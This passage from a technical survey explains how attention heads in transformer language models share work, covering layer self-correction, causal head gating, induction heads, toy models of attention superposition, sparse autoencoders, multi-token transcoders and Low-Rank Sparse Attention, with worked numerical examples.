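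Later layers also counteract earlier ones in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 exact opposites. When they doubled one layer's contribution before the next layer read it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Removing the contribution often made the next layer write in the same direction as the removed contribution.

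Feed-forward layers seem to do most of this reversing. The measurements were made on whole layers, so we can't tell from them which heads' outputs survive. The reversal was also absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there. But in many newer models, it means a head's direct effect may overstate how much of its output remains one layer later.

### Heads that matter only in some combinations

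Ablating heads one at a time tests each head only with all the others intact. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts all the heads at once. It freezes the model's weights, gives every head a gate between 0 and 1, and fits the gates so that the model predicts the text of a task as well as possible. Starting from those values, it fits the gates twice more, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them.

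A head is facilitating if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and interfering if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant to the task, given the settings of the other gates. Switching the heads off one at a time confirmed these labels, since predictions got worse without facilitating heads and better without interfering ones.

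Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each of four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The percentages below are the lowest and highest among the four models:

```
                     facilitating in    facilitating in
                     all ten runs       at least one run
syntax                 0.7 - 1.5%         67.9 - 72.8%
common sense           3.0 - 18.7%        56.6 - 75.4%
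mathematics           18.3 - 38.3%        74.4 - 81.1%
```

For syntax, around 70% of the heads were useful in some run, but hardly any were useful in all of them. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation between runs may come from the fitting procedure, but there is too much of it for a single list of "the syntax heads" to be very informative. Heads were less interchangeable for mathematics.

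The method can also separate groups of heads. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on five word tasks so that the model could still infer a task from examples but could no longer follow a written instruction. They then applied the same gates to a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy from examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy from instructions fell from 98% to zero. Gates fitted for the reverse effect were less selective, reducing accuracy from examples to zero but also reducing accuracy from instructions to 21%. The two abilities use partly different heads, and gating identifies those heads but does not show what each one computes.

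### Improving one head can hurt the model

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, changed a head instead of removing it. Their model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Its input is two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that it must label. By the end of training, every head in the second layer attends mostly to the correct label and copies it to the output. On average, though, the heads put only about 0.8 of their attention on that label.

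To put more weight on the correct label, the researchers sharpened one head's attention pattern, raising its largest weights and lowering the others. This improved the head's performance when all other second-layer heads were switched off, but often made the whole model worse when all the heads were active.

A made-up case shows how this can happen even though the outputs add. Suppose head 1 puts 0.9 of its weight on the correct label in three texts and 0.35 in a fourth, with the rest on the wrong label. Doubling its scores before the softmax squares the weights and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.988 and 0.35 becomes 0.225. The average weight on the correct label rises from 0.763 to 0.797. But suppose head 2 puts 0.7 on the correct label in the fourth text:

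```
fourth text               correct label           wrong label
before sharpening      0.35  + 0.7 = 1.05      0.65  + 0.3 = 0.95
after sharpening       0.225 + 0.7 = 0.925     0.775 + 0.3 = 1.075
```

The model now gets this text wrong. Where head 1 favoured a wrong prediction, it did so only weakly, so head 2's output could outweigh it. In the real model too, no attention or feed-forward layer follows the second layer, so the interaction must arise after the heads' outputs are added, in the conversion to a prediction or in a final normalisation.

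Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads share the storage of 12,800 image classes, a form of attention superposition, though they call their evidence preliminary. They contrast this result with an earlier small model of theirs, in which the heads' contributions to the task were additive. Whether a head can be judged alone may therefore depend on the task and on how many associations the layer has to store.

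### Induction heads and other stable roles

Despite these interactions, some heads have roles that we can state in advance and test. The best example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. During the repetition, an induction head attends from each token to the one that followed it the first time, and increases the probability of that token. Because the sequence is random, memorised training phrases can't produce this result. The test also defines in advance what the head should do with tokens it has never seen together, so a head can fail it.

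Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, in 34 transformers with more than 50,000 head ablations. For small models with only attention layers, they regard the evidence that induction heads account for most of this improvement as strong and causal. For large models the evidence is mostly correlational.

Rushing and Nanda say, though only anecdotally, that self-repair doesn't seem to happen for induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. If so, removing one of these heads gives a better estimate of its importance than removing a Name Mover gives of the Name Mover's importance.

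Voita and colleagues found stable roles in translation models too. Some heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. In the subtitle model, one head attended most strongly from a verb to its subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% accuracy for always choosing the most common relative position. Pruning removed heads with positional and grammatical roles last. In every model they trained, the most important head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

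Even an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer to copy information about each token into the next position. Without this information, the induction head could not find the token that followed A. In Singh and colleagues' model, heads in the second layer first worked as induction heads. Later in training, the heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead. The second layer barely changed, but its heads now contributed to a different strategy, in which the model picks whichever of the two labels it has memorised for the character.

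The same behaviour can also serve different purposes within one trained model. The "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small includes heads that pass the random-sequence test. In the sentences this circuit handles, they mainly pass later heads the position where the repeated name first appeared, which helps those heads avoid that name. The test reliably identifies what such a head attends to and copies, but the model can use the result differently in different texts.

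### When to remove heads together

We need joint ablations when several heads write similar information, or when later parts of the model might change their output when a head is missing. For two heads, we can take the loss caused by removing both and subtract the losses caused by removing each one alone. The result is 1 for the saturating step in the earlier table, −1 for the threshold step, and 0 if the effects are independent. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing them all is feasible. But if three heads are each sufficient for a task, removing any two still has no effect.

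*Interpretability in the Wild* uses joint removals to check whether a proposed circuit is complete. A complete circuit should behave like the full model whichever of the circuit's heads we remove from both. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task, either of which is enough, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit will perform as well as the whole model. The omission shows up when we remove all of that circuit's heads from both the proposed circuit and the model. The proposed circuit then has nothing left, while the model still performs the task through the second circuit.

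The 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. On its own, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's score difference. It also stayed close to the model when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as all the Name Movers. Then they searched for the most damaging subsets by adding one component at a time. For the worst subset, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, compared with an original score difference of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually could not interpret them.

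## Small models with more attention jobs than heads

Groups of heads may be hard to interpret because several heads can share a single job. This is difficult to check in a language model because nobody has a full list of its jobs. In a small model, researchers can choose the jobs and then see how the heads divide them.

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* that a layer can store more attention features than it has heads by spreading each feature over several heads. An attention feature is a hypothetical elementary operation, with one rule for where to attend and one for what to move. This idea, now called attention superposition, extends an earlier hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and tolerating some overlap between directions.

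### Skip-trigrams

The 2023 experiment used skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "A ... B, then C". If the current token is B and A occurred earlier, C becomes more likely to come next, as in "keep ... in mind". A head can implement the rule by attending from B to A, with an OV matrix that turns A into a higher score for C.

One head has trouble with two skip-trigrams that begin with the same token, such as the earlier "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Jermyn, Olah and Henighan built a task from such conflicts. They trained one-layer models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams, such as "0 ... 1, then 4" and "0 ... 2, then 5", occurred more often than they would by chance.

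When the data contained more of these conflicting skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying one head's share of a skip-trigram in isolation can be misleading.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained how two heads can solve the task for a large number of skip-trigrams. Head 1 always attends to the current token and raises the score of that token's completion (4 after 1, 5 after 2), whether or not the text contains 0. If the text contains 0, head 2 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the negative of head 1's output.

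Suppose head 1 adds s to the completion's score, and head 2 puts weight w on token 0 and the rest on the current token. The total is

```
s - (1 - w) s  =  w s
```

When the text contains no 0, w is zero and the two heads cancel. Adding a 0 brings w close to 1, so the completion gets nearly the full score. The current token determines the answer, and token 0 only switches off the cancellation.

The task needs one head that copies the current token's completion and another that copies it with the opposite sign. That makes two jobs for two heads, which undermines the original interpretation. There seemed to be more jobs than heads only because the researchers had counted each skip-trigram as a job. Conerly and colleagues wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description. They also noted that trained models don't separate the two roles this cleanly,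 and each head takes some of the skip-trigrams.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation, and it requires more features than dimensions. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers by using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Its neurons respond to both x and y, so they look polysemantic, but the network has only two features, x + y and x − y, and enough dimensions for both. The post also notes that a one-layer transformer is not simply a sum of skip-trigrams, because softmax lets one token suppress another's contribution. Head 2 uses this suppression when it attends to 0.

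*Gated Attention Blocks* repeated the task with four heads and five skip-trigrams. It counted a head as encoding a skip-trigram if the model still chose the right completion when any combination of the other heads was removed. By this test, single heads encoded four of the skip-trigrams, and the fifth needed all four heads. The researchers then trained an eight-head layer to reproduce the original layer's output, with a gate on every attention weight and a penalty for opening several heads' gates on the same pair of tokens. In the new layer, each skip-trigram had its own head.

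This shows that a wider layer can do the same task with one head per skip-trigram, but not that the original layer contained five separate operations. The penalty favours one head per skip-trigram, and the two-head solution works without it. The researchers did not investigate how the original four heads computed their answers.

### A task that depends on two earlier tokens

Greenspan and Wynroe's 2023 task removes the conflict over the current token. The text always ends in 0, and two of the earlier tokens are signals, each a number from 1 to 4. The correct answer depends on which pair of signals occurs, regardless of order. The two signals can be the same, so there are ten possible pairs. What a head should write after attending to one signal depends on the other, which it may not be attending to.

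Models with two heads of width 5 solved this perfectly. Each head attended to its most preferred signal in the text, and the two heads had opposite orders of preference. For a text containing 3 and 4, this gives

```
           order of preference    attends to    pairs it supports
head 1         2, 3, 4, 1             3         3-3, 3-4, 3-1
head 2         1, 4, 3, 2             4         4-4, 4-3, 4-2
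```

Head 1 would have attended to 2 if the text contained it, so attending to 3 rules out the pair 3-2. Head 2 rules out 4-1 in the same way. The only pair that both heads support is 3-4, and their outputs add up on it.

However, a single head can also do this task if its width is at least 4. It attends equally to the two signals and averages their contributions to each pair's score. A signal contributes 3 to the pair made of that signal twice, 2 to every other pair that contains it, and 0 to the rest. If the signals are 3 and 4, the correct pair scores 2, the pairs 3-3 and 4-4 score 1.5, and every other pair scores 1 or less. If both signals are 3, the correct pair scores 3 and the next best scores 2. The ten answers therefore don't require ten attention features, and splitting the task between two heads is again only one possible solution.

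A version with two heads of width 1 is harder to explain this way. The heads pass on only two numbers, yet the model still distinguished all ten pairs. In heads this narrow, Greenspan and Wynroe saw a different, less readable mechanism, with both attending to the same signals to varying degrees.

### Five features in two heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built five known features into the training data so that they didn't have to decide what counts as a feature. Each feature f has an attention pattern A_f and an OV matrix OV_f. The OV matrices are random and stay fixed during training, while the patterns and the token vectors X are newly generated for each sample. Most entries in both the patterns and the OV matrices are zero (they are sparse). The target is the sum of A_f X OV_f over the five features, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers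 with zero.

The model receives the five patterns and must compress them into two heads. It learns a single 2 × 5 mixing matrix M, which it applies to both the patterns and the OV matrices:

```
pattern of head h       B_h  =  sum over f of  M[h,f] A_f
OV matrix of head h     O_h  =  sum over g of  M[h,g] OV_g
```

Substituting these into the layer's output before the ReLU gives

```
sum over h of  B_h X O_h
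    =  sum over h, f, g of  M[h,f] M[h,g]  A_f X OV_g
    =  sum over f, g of  (M^T M)[f,g]  A_f X OV_g
```

The model needs only the terms with f = g. All others are cross terms, which here pair one feature's pattern with another feature's OV matrix.

Each column of M is a vector in the plane that represents one feature. The entry (M^T M)[f,g] is the inner product of columns f and g, so a cross term is zero only if the two vectors are at right angles. Five nonzero vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. Using separate mixing matrices for the patterns and the OV matrices wouldn't help, because their product would still have rank 2 at most. The 5×5 identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and no cross terms, has rank 5.

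When the researchers plotted the five columns after training, the arrangement strongly resembled the regular shapes in earlier models of superposed neurons. Five evenly spaced unit vectors are a convenient illustration. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with an inner product of −0.809. If only feature 1 is attending to anything at some token, the layer computes

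```
A_1 X (OV_1 + 0.309 OV_2 - 0.809 OV_3 - 0.809 OV_4 + 0.309 OV_5)
```

The other four OV matrices contribute even though their own patterns are inactive, because OV matrices are weights and don't switch off.

### Why sparsity helps

Suppose each OV matrix writes 1 to its own coordinate, whichever attention pattern supplies the content. With only feature 1 active, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The two heads produce (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309), and the ReLU changes the negative entries to 0, giving (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309). The squared error is 0.19. Giving two features a head each and dropping the other three would instead produce an average squared error of 0.6 when one of the five features is active.

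Now let features 1 and 3 be active together. The outputs add up to (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5), so the largest number is in coordinate 2, which should be zero. Averaging over all choices of active features gives

```
features active at once              1      2      3      4      5
error with five shared features    0.19   0.94   1.19   2.07   5.00
error with two, dropping three     0.60   1.20   1.80   2.40   3.00
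```

Sharing has its largest relative advantage when only one feature is active. When all five are active, their contributions cancel and the layer outputs zero. A model should therefore gain most from sharing if it rarely needs several of the features at the same token.

This example depends on the ReLU. Without it, the error for one active feature would be 1.5, and shortening all five vectors could reduce it only to 0.6, the same error as dropping three features. The example may also explain why the researchers tended not to see superposition when the OV matrices were dense. Dense matrices all write to the same coordinates, so the unwanted terms mix with the wanted ones and the ReLU can't remove them separately.

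More heads reduce the overlap. For n unit vectors in a space with H dimensions, one for each head, the average squared inner product between different vectors is at least (n − H)/(H(n − 1)). The five evenly spaced vectors reach this minimum of 0.375. A GPT-2 small layer has 12 heads, so the minimum for 1,000 features is 0.082, or a typical inner product of about 0.29 in size. Adding features barely increases this figure, so the number active at once matters more than the total.

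### Patterns the model has to learn

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites the five-feature model as a direct demonstration of attention superposition. The model shows that training can find a useful compression of five features into two heads, but its heads are much freer than real ones. They receive the correct patterns as input and may combine them with negative weights. With the five evenly spaced vectors, one row of M can be (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309), which sums to zero. Mixing five patterns whose rows each sum to 1 with these weights would give a pattern whose rows sum to 0, which a softmax can't produce. A real head would also have to compute its pattern from a single QK matrix on every text.

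*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines a head that learns its own attention scores. In one test, a single head of width 5 had to link between 5 and 10 pairs of features. Most singular vectors of its QK matrix still represented one pair each. The surplus pairs mainly shared the smallest singular vector, so the head could confuse them with one another. This preliminary result suggests that a head with too many jobs may still do the most important ones without interference.

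### Two regression tasks in three heads

He, Pan and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*) trained the attention patterns as well, with an ordinary softmax. Their model has one attention layer. Every text contains 40 examples, each a list of input numbers x with an answer y, followed by a new input whose answer the model has to predict from the examples. An answer is a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise, and the weights change from text to text.

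For a single task, the model learns a positive and a negative head. The positive head attends slightly more to examples whose inputs resemble the new one, and the negative head slightly less. With small scores, the weights on example j are approximately

```
positive head     (1 + ω c_j) / 40
negative head     (1 - ω c_j) / 40
```

Here c_j is the inner product of the new input with example j's input, after subtracting the average input of the examples. The model multiplies the positive head's weighted average of the answers by μ and the negative head's by −μ. The equal weights of 1/40 cancel, leaving

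```
prediction  =  (2 μ ω / 40) · sum over j of  c_j y_j
```

This is roughly one step of gradient descent on the examples. In a trained model, ω was about 0.13 and μ about 3.5. Neither head makes this prediction alone, because each head's output also contains a multiple of the average answer, which only the other head removes. With more than two heads, the model learned the same prediction rule and sometimes left a head unused.

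He and colleagues then gave the model two tasks with six inputs. Task 1 depends on inputs 1 to 4 and task 2 on inputs 3 to 6. With four heads, the model used a separate pair of heads for each task, one positive and one negative, and each pair ignored the two inputs irrelevant to its task. With two heads, one pair served both tasks and used all six inputs for each. More generally, if there are N tasks and at least 2N heads, He and colleagues expect each task to get its own group of two or more heads.

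With three heads, all of them worked on both tasks. One was negative and one positive, while the third was negative for task 1 and positive for task 2. The exact arrangement varied between training runs. These simplified weights, chosen to match the pattern they describe, show how it can work:

```
            weight on inputs           weight on answers
           1-2     3-4     5-6         task 1    task 2
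head 1      0      -1      -1            -1        -2
head 2      1       1       0             2         1
head 3     -1       0       1            -1         1
```

Task 1's dependence on inputs 5 and 6 is each head's weight on those inputs times its weight for task 1, summed over the heads: (−1)(−1) + 0 · 2 + 1 · (−1) = 0. The sum is 3 for inputs 1 and 2 and for inputs 3 and 4. For task 2, the sum is 0 for inputs 1 and 2 and 3 for each of the other pairs. Each task therefore uses exactly the inputs it should, because the unwanted terms cancel across the three heads. Someone who looked only at head 3 would wrongly conclude that task 1 uses inputs 5 and 6.

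He and colleagues call this superposition and expect it whenever the number of heads lies between 2 and 2N. The three-head case is milder than five features in two heads because no interference has to remain. In this approximation, the weights for each task must sum to zero across the heads, so H heads allow H − 1 independent choices. Three heads are therefore enough for two tasks, and N + 1 heads for N tasks. The approximation depends on nearly uniform attention. With ω at 0.13, an example with c_j = 1 gets only about 14% more weight than one with c_j = 0, so the softmax behaves almost linearly. Heads that put nearly all their weight on one token would not combine so simply.

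Sharing can also be very expensive. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* considers a layer that receives n whole numbers between 1 and M, and two linear readouts that must return the smallest and the largest. The proof shows that a single head must satisfy

```
d (1 + p + log2 L)  ≥  the smaller of  1 + √(M - 1)  and  (n - 1)/2
```

with both quantities on the right rounded down. Here d is the width of the values, p their number of binary places and L their greatest length. If M is 100,000,001 and n is at least 20,003, the left side must be at least 10,001. With one head for each readout, a width of 148 and whole-number entries are enough, and the left side is only about 680 for each head.

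The difficulty comes from how attention weights vary with the numbers. Any long sequence of different weights contains a long rising or falling subsequence. In a list drawn from a rising subsequence, the smallest number gets the least weight, so its value vector must stand out against those of all the larger numbers. In a falling subsequence, the largest number has the same problem. Both readouts must be right for every list, so this layer can't benefit from the sparsity that kept the error from sharing low in the five-feature model.

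### From small models to language models

The five-feature and regression models show that training can produce heads that each do part of several jobs, and that a job can be simple even if no head does it alone. How often this happens in language models depends on how many attention features they need and how often they need several at once, both of which the researchers chose in the small models. The skip-trigram task also shows that people can miscount the jobs even when they wrote the training data.

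One open problem listed in Anthropic's 2024 update is to find a small model that resembles part of a language model and demonstrably does not use superposition. Without such examples for comparison, it is hard to say which properties of a task make sharing likely.

Luger and colleagues describe a possible test of a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that has three unrelated behaviours, which is to replace it with several heads that each isolate one behaviour and see whether together they reproduce the original. They consider this more direct than the evidence they collected from the head's activations. Testing for jobs spread over several heads requires the opposite kind of replacement, in which one feature can draw on many heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues built one by mixing a language model's own attention patterns linearly, as the five-feature model does, and took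 the results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

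## Language-model features that need several heads

Researchers look for attention features in a trained language model by training a second network to reproduce what an attention layer does. The second network has many parts but can use only a few of them at each token. Parts whose function a person can describe are candidates for the layer's attention features. Researchers can then check how many of the original heads each part draws on.

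### Features in a layer's combined output

A sparse autoencoder turns a vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. Each position in the list corresponds to a learned feature with a fixed direction. The number at that position, called the feature's activation, sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small on the concatenated weighted sums of all 12 heads, taken before the output matrix. They did not train one for each head because that could miss features that several heads produce together. Depending on the layer, an average of 3 to 21 features were active per token. Zeroing a layer's output makes the model's predictions worse, and using the autoencoder's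 reconstruction instead avoided 76% to 99% of that damage. The researchers examined 30 features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them.

Since the input keeps the heads side by side, each feature's direction consists of 12 slices, one per head. Kissane and colleagues measure a head's share of a feature by dividing the length of its slice by the total length of all 12. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of learned features, gives these shares for a layer-9 feature that responds to phrases about replacement:

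```
head            2      9      6      0     1 and 3     5     4, 7, 8, 10     11
share (each)   0.26   0.19   0.12   0.09    0.05      0.04      0.03        0.02
```

How widely this feature is spread across heads depends on the measure. It takes nine heads to reach 90% of the sum of the lengths, but only four to reach 90% of the sum of the squared lengths, about half of which comes from head 2. These shares describe only the autoencoder's weights. The feature's activation before the ReLU is a sum with one term per head, and the heads that contribute most of it can change from one text to the next.

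The features helped explain the "Mary and John" circuit, where early heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that carry this signal, and all three seemed to depend on whether the name had come before or after the word "and". They tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. When the other sentences had different names and extra filler text but kept the order around "and", 93% of the score difference remained, compared with 43% when the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside".

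### Where the 90% figure comes from

As evidence for attention superposition, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* cites failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. The figure comes from an inspection of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, which Kissane and colleagues also report. The ten features with the highest share for each head were checked for a common theme. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, about 90%, seemed to do at least two different jobs.

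Kissane and colleagues counted the heads that perform several tasks, and they could describe many of those tasks. For example, one head in layer 10 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. They checked this on artificial texts for the two tasks by removing each head in the layer. Removing this head hurt predictions most on both tasks.

The inspection provides little evidence about features that need several heads, because it covered only the features that depended most on a single head. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several jobs without any superposition. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A GPT-2 head can write in up to 64 directions, so it can use different directions for unrelated jobs.

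### Multi-token transcoders

An autoencoder trained on a layer's output learns what the layer writes at a token, but not which tokens the information came from. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues presented the multi-token transcoder, which learns both together. It takes the residual stream for a whole text at the input of a layer and predicts what the attention layer will add. Each feature f has an encoder vector e_f, a list of head loadings m_f and a decoder vector d_f. With biases left out, the computation is

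```
encode    s_f[j]    =  ReLU(x_j · e_f)                    for every token j
move      B_f       =  sum over h of  m_f[h] A_h
          t_f[i]    =  sum over j of  B_f[i,j] s_f[j]     for every token i
decode    output_i  =  sum over f of  t_f[i] d_f
```

The encoder detects the feature at each token. A mixture of the layer's own attention patterns, A_h, then moves the feature's activations between tokens, and the decoder writes a fixed direction wherever they arrive.

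In the earlier two-head example, the second token's attention patterns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). A feature with a loading of 0.5 on each head uses their average, (0.55, 0.45). If the feature's encoder gives 2 for the first token and 0 for the second, the second token receives 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 times the decoder vector. The feature applies the same loadings to every text, even though the heads' patterns change. Jermyn and colleagues also include a pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so a feature can keep information at the token it came from.

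In 100,000-feature transcoders trained on an 18-layer model, one feature attends to surprising tokens, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features rely mainly on heads already known as induction heads. A common type of feature gives positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one. Softmax weights can't be negative, so the original layer would need at least two heads to do this.

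Jermyn and colleagues tested whether features need several heads by training another version in which each feature could use only one. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token as the one whose features could mix heads. Its features were also harder to interpret and much more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

A single-head feature is a special case of a mixed one, so the mixed version should fit at least as well if both train properly. The informative result is the size of the gap. But even a large gap doesn't require more features than heads, as two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small illustrate. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 attends to the token that followed an earlier match even if only one token matches. Head 5.1 does so mainly when at least two tokens in a row match. In rounded numbers close to theirs,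 the attention weights are

```
                                head 5.1    head 5.5    sum
one matching token                0.3         0.7       1.0
two or more matching tokens       0.7         0.7       1.4
```

Suppose both heads copy the attended token in the same way. A mixed feature with a loading of 1 on each head reproduces the sums in both rows. A feature restricted to head 5.5 gives the same output in both rows, so the single-head version needs a second feature for head 5.1. That doubles the number of active features, even though there are only two heads and we can describe what each does. The experiment is good evidence that combining heads gives a shorter description of the layer, but weaker evidence for attention superposition.

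In another comparison, Jermyn and colleagues let an ordinary autoencoder choose the features and then learned which single head should move each one. The results were much harder to interpret than the features of either transcoder. This suggests that we should jointly learn where a layer attends and what it moves, as parts of one attention feature.

The number of features also depends on how much information each one is allowed to move. A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so an operation that copies many kinds of information has to be split into many features. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar head loadings, hoping to find small groups for skip-trigrams and large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no natural boundary between narrow and wide operations. Luger and colleagues also warn that such methods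 split copying into many features when it may be better understood as one behaviour. A layer with 100,000 features therefore doesn't necessarily perform 100,000 different operations.

### Features that span layers

Jermyn and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the heads' value vectors. One autoencoder covered all the heads in layer 4 of the 18-layer model, another covered those in layer 10, and a third covered both layers. They chose the layers with the clearest induction heads. At equal error, the third autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the first two together. We would expect roughly this result if the two layers needed similar numbers of features and almost every feature served both.

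This result shows that the two layers have much of their content in common. Jermyn and colleagues consider it significant evidence for attention representations that span layers, but it doesn't show that the layers perform one attention operation together. Value vectors don't depend on the attention patterns, and both layers read a residual stream in which earlier information can persist. For example, heads in both layers could read that a token is a surname, even if one attends to it from the next word and the other from the end of the paragraph.

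Attention outputs depend on the attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues also tried features that covered the outputs of several layers, and these balanced error and sparsity somewhat better than separate features for each layer. They see this as some further evidence of features that span layers.

### A wide layer with a simplicity penalty

Transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious method called an attention replacement layer. It has many more heads than the original layer and is trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each head has its own QK and OV matrices and is meant to be one attention feature.

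A layer can divide the same computation among its heads in many ways, so the training needs a reason to prefer one of them. The researchers proposed a penalty for each head, added up over the layer:

```
penalty  =  ( nuclear norm of QK  ×  nuclear norm of OV )^b        1/2 < b < 1
```

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. If a matrix has N singular values of 1 and the rest are zero, its nuclear norm is N.

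Suppose k unrelated skip-trigrams each need one direction in the QK matrix and one in the OV matrix, all of strength 1. If a single head does all of them, both norms are k and the penalty is (k × k)^b, or k^(2b). With k separate heads, each has a penalty of 1 and the total is k. Since b is greater than 1/2, using separate heads gives a lower total penalty.

Suppose an induction operation matches tokens along N directions and copies information along M directions. A single head that performs it has a penalty of (NM)^b. Any match may require copying any of the information, so splitting the operation into rank-1 heads takes one head for each combination of a matching direction and a copying direction. These NM heads have a total penalty of NM, so the single head's penalty is lower because b is less than 1.

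With b = 3/4 and k = N = M = 10, the penalties are

```
                            one head     rank-1 heads
ten skip-trigrams             31.6            10
one induction operation       31.6           100
```

The single head has the same penalty in both cases. Splitting the skip-trigrams across heads keeps the penalty low because each matching direction goes with only one copying direction. At b = 1/2, splitting the skip-trigrams would no longer reduce the penalty, and at b = 1, neither would keeping induction in one head.

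The induction calculation assumes that the effects of the QK directions add up, but the softmax prevents this. We can avoid the problem by splitting only the OV matrix. Ten heads, each with the full QK matrix and one copying direction, together reproduce the original head exactly. Their total is 10 × 10^(3/4), or 56.2, which is still more than 31.6.

The nuclear norm takes a lot of computation during training. The researchers can instead penalise the squared entries of W_Q and W_K, the two factors of the QK matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ, which takes much less. Over all ways of factoring the same matrix, the smallest possible sum of squares is twice its nuclear norm.

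Training was difficult. Some of the new heads implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Running many heads efficiently was an engineering problem, and the researchers had to choose many settings without a clear measure of which version was better. They suspect the results were messy mainly because of poor training, and think the method could probably work, though not easily. They then moved on to simpler experiments, including the transcoders.

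### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), a wide replacement layer with stronger restrictions. Each unit reads one number from every token and writes in one direction, so its OV matrix has rank 1. The QK matrices keep the original head width, but many units share each one. At each token, only the units with the largest activations contribute to the output.

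The researchers trained Lorsa on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of Pythia-160M, an open model about the size of GPT-2 small. The numbers per layer are

```
                            Pythia-160M               Llama-3.1-8B
                        original     Lorsa        original      Lorsa
heads or units             12     about 6,000        32     about 32,000
separate QK matrices       12          96            32         256
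active per token           12          64            32         128
weights, millions         2.25         18            64         512
```

Lorsa has 500 to 1,000 times as many units as the original layer has heads, but only eight times as many QK matrices. Most of the extra units therefore come from dividing OV matrices, which is possible for any head. The researchers note that a group of units with the same QK matrix is almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only some of its OV directions are active at once.

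Many units are easy to describe. Some perform induction only for certain tokens, such as "you", and others find abbreviations in parentheses or the next number in a sequence. When Llama processes the prompt "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4 to 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so together the units identify the number.

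To compare Lorsa with autoencoders, the researchers had GPT-4o write a description of each unit or feature and then use the description to predict activations on other texts. In 24 comparisons in the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

They also estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit, averaging over more than a million tokens. The main text says that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads. The appendix gives a higher figure for Pythia-160M. It counts the fewest heads whose contributions together exceed 90%:

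```
heads needed       one       two      three     more than three
share of units     1/2       1/4       1/8            1/8
```

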